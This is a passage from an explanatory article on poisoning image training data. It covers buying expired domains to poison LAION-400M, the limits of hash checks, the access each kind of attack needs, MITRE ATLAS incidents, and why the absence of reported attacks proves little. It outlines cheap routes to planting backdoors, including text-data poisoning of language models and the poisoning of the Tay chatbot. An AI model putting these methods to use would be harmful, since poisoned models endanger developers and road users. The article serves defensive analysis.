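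The attacker can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose images already have captions containing the desired wrong label. If the caption is "a red fire engine" and the new picture shows a stop sign, the training program receives a wrong label. Software extracted the captions in the data sets of captioned web images from web pages, so they count as automatic labels here.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, then trained a model to match pictures with text. The model mislabelled the image they had targeted in 60% of attempts. Attacks intended to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene succeeded over 90% of the time.

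The $60 price covers any images, even those with useless captions. For the training experiment, the researchers assumed a budget of $1,000 for domains with suitable captions, which is a better estimate of what a working attack would have cost. That is still little money, and the attacker needs no login, malware or contact with the developer.

### Did anyone do it, and what did the maintainers change?

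The same researchers looked for signs that someone had already used the method by searching for domains that had changed owners since the data set's release and now returned different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million images, one domain with more than ten images fitted this description. A domain trader had bought it and was showing an advertisement.

The researchers found no such domain in LAION-400M, but they sampled only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains that hosted at least one changed image by August 2022, including the 700 with the most changes. A random sample of 4,000 would have only about a 0.1% chance of including any particular domain. The search is therefore fairly good evidence against a large attack before August 2022, but it provides little evidence about one that used a few small domains.

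The researchers advised maintainers to publish a hash of every image, so that a download program can discard any picture that has changed. The maintainers of six data sets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, followed this advice. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Three data sets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

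Publishing hashes doesn't mean anyone checks them. Two older face image datasets included hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

A strict check also discards usable pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. A strict check would therefore discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the pictures still available. Many such changes are harmless, for example when a website resizes its pictures. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes it.

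### What does the attacker have to reach?

The attacks differ more in the access they need than in their mathematics.

| The attacker can reach | What this allows | What else it takes | Strongest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a street that the cameras pass | evasion, and perhaps poisoning of recordings | a pattern that works on the unknown model | tests on production cars, for evasion only |
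| a website or upload form that supplies images | targeted poisoning or a backdoor | images that survive selection | laboratory training runs, purchased domains |
| the labelling service or its files | wrong labels for chosen images | a stolen login, an insider or an unprotected server | laboratory training runs |
| their own phone during an identity check | a false video | a victim's personal details and photographs | the Shanghai fraud |
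| a data link inside someone else's car | any change to the picture or the output | physical or network access to that car | laboratory devices and small test cars |

Gupta and Passerone think that poisoning generally needs privileged access. They rate physical attacks on the input as easier, because the attacker needs no lasting access to the vehicle and can repeat the attack elsewhere with cheap objects. Carlini's 2021 attack seems to contradict this ranking, because the attacker only had to add unlabelled images, but it targeted a different pipeline from the one Gupta and Passerone describe.

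The survey's view fits a carmaker that trains only on recordings from its own vehicles and keeps them on private servers. To insert Carlini's blended images, an attacker would have to break into the upload link or the storage. Without that access, the attacker can change only the scene the cameras record, and nobody has shown that doing so would poison the model.

Carlini's view applies to a developer who collects pictures from the web or accepts them from users. Suppose a dashcam app gathers one million unlabelled frames from its customers. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 poisoned frames, which 20 accounts could supply by uploading 50 each. The attacker also has to know roughly how the developer trains the model, and the poisoned frames have to get past any filtering.

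Publishing something doesn't guarantee that it reaches a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a study of text data, found that comments planted in public discussions could end up in the final training data. Advertisements on the same kind of web page did not, because the text-extraction program never picked up their main content. Image collections have their own filters, such as duplicate removal, and an attacker would have to test each route in the same way.

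Many pipelines fall between these two cases. A carmaker may keep its recordings private but label them with a downloaded model that learned from captioned web images. In principle, an attacker could buy domains to plant a backdoor in that model, then put the trigger on objects in the street so that the model mislabels them. Neither step needs privileged access. Nobody seems to have tested this combination. The experiment on LAION-400M changed the label of single chosen images, which is easier than planting a trigger that works in a street.

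### Do researchers assume too much access?

Eykholt and colleagues argue that research on such attacks often assumes more access than a real attacker would have. Their main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital employee who wants to read a patient's file without setting off an alarm. The employee requests other files as well, to make the request that matters look normal. Even in the version of the attack that assumes less knowledge, the employee has accurate knowledge of about 24,700 of the hospital's requests in a week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. The employee is also assumed to have full access to the alarm's model. Normally only technical staff would have that access, and they could simply bypass the alarm.

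The same objection applies to some attacks on vision systems. An intruder who can rewrite a carmaker's label files could also delete the data or copy the model. But unlike those cruder attacks, poisoning can have an effect that remains in the trained model after the developer has found and removed the intruder, which might be useful to a saboteur, though not to a thief.

Intruders do sometimes get this kind of access, according to MITRE ATLAS:

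- In 2020, a security researcher got into a private code repository of the face recognition company Clearview AI, because a wrong setting let anyone register an account. The repository contained keys to storage with 70,000 video samples.
- In December 2022, someone published a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used program library for training models. For five days, anyone who installed the preview version on Linux in the usual way received it.
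- In 2023, Trend Micro researchers found over 8,000 unprotected stores of packaged software on the internet. About 70% of them also allowed outsiders to make changes, and the stores contained over 1,000 different AI models.
- From September 2023, attackers took over exposed computer clusters running Ray, a program for large AI workloads, and continued for at least seven months.

In the PyTorch and Ray cases, the attackers took data or computing power. ATLAS reports no altered training images in any of the four cases. These cases are evidence that attackers can realistically get privileged access, but they also suggest that criminals who get it can usually make more money by using it for something other than poisoning a model.

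Eykholt and colleagues cite a 2020 Microsoft survey that found concern about adversarial attacks in industry, but such concern doesn't show how often attacks happen.

### How much does a lack of incidents prove?

In the slides for a talk on the purchased domains, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical* (Carlini, 2023), Carlini wrote that there were about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning but almost no "real" attacks. He said this was because researchers often study what an attack could do but neglect whether anyone could carry it out.

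Another possible explanation is that victims don't notice attacks or don't report them. This is more plausible for poisoning than for the tax and unemployment frauds, which left payments that could be traced. A well-made backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary images, and if it makes a car miss a stop sign, the failure looks like any other detection error. Companies that do discover an attack may also prefer not to disclose it.

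A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. If n attacks have taken place, and each has an independent probability d of becoming public, the chance that none has become public is

(1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 1%, there is about a 61% chance that none of 50 attacks would leave a public trace. With d = 20%, the chance that all ten of ten attacks would stay hidden is only about 11%. Nobody knows d for poisoned vision systems, so the lack of public cases can't rule out a few dozen hidden attacks. It isn't evidence for them either, since there would also be no public cases if no attacks had happened.

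Outsiders have poisoned systems outside computer vision. In 2016, users of the website 4chan fed abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. They needed only the ability to send it messages. Around 2020, someone uploaded many machine-made variants of one ransomware program to a virus-sharing platform. Some no longer ran but were still classified as the same ransomware. This is the closest of these cases to poisoning an automatically labelled collection, although ATLAS names no model that learned anything wrong from it.
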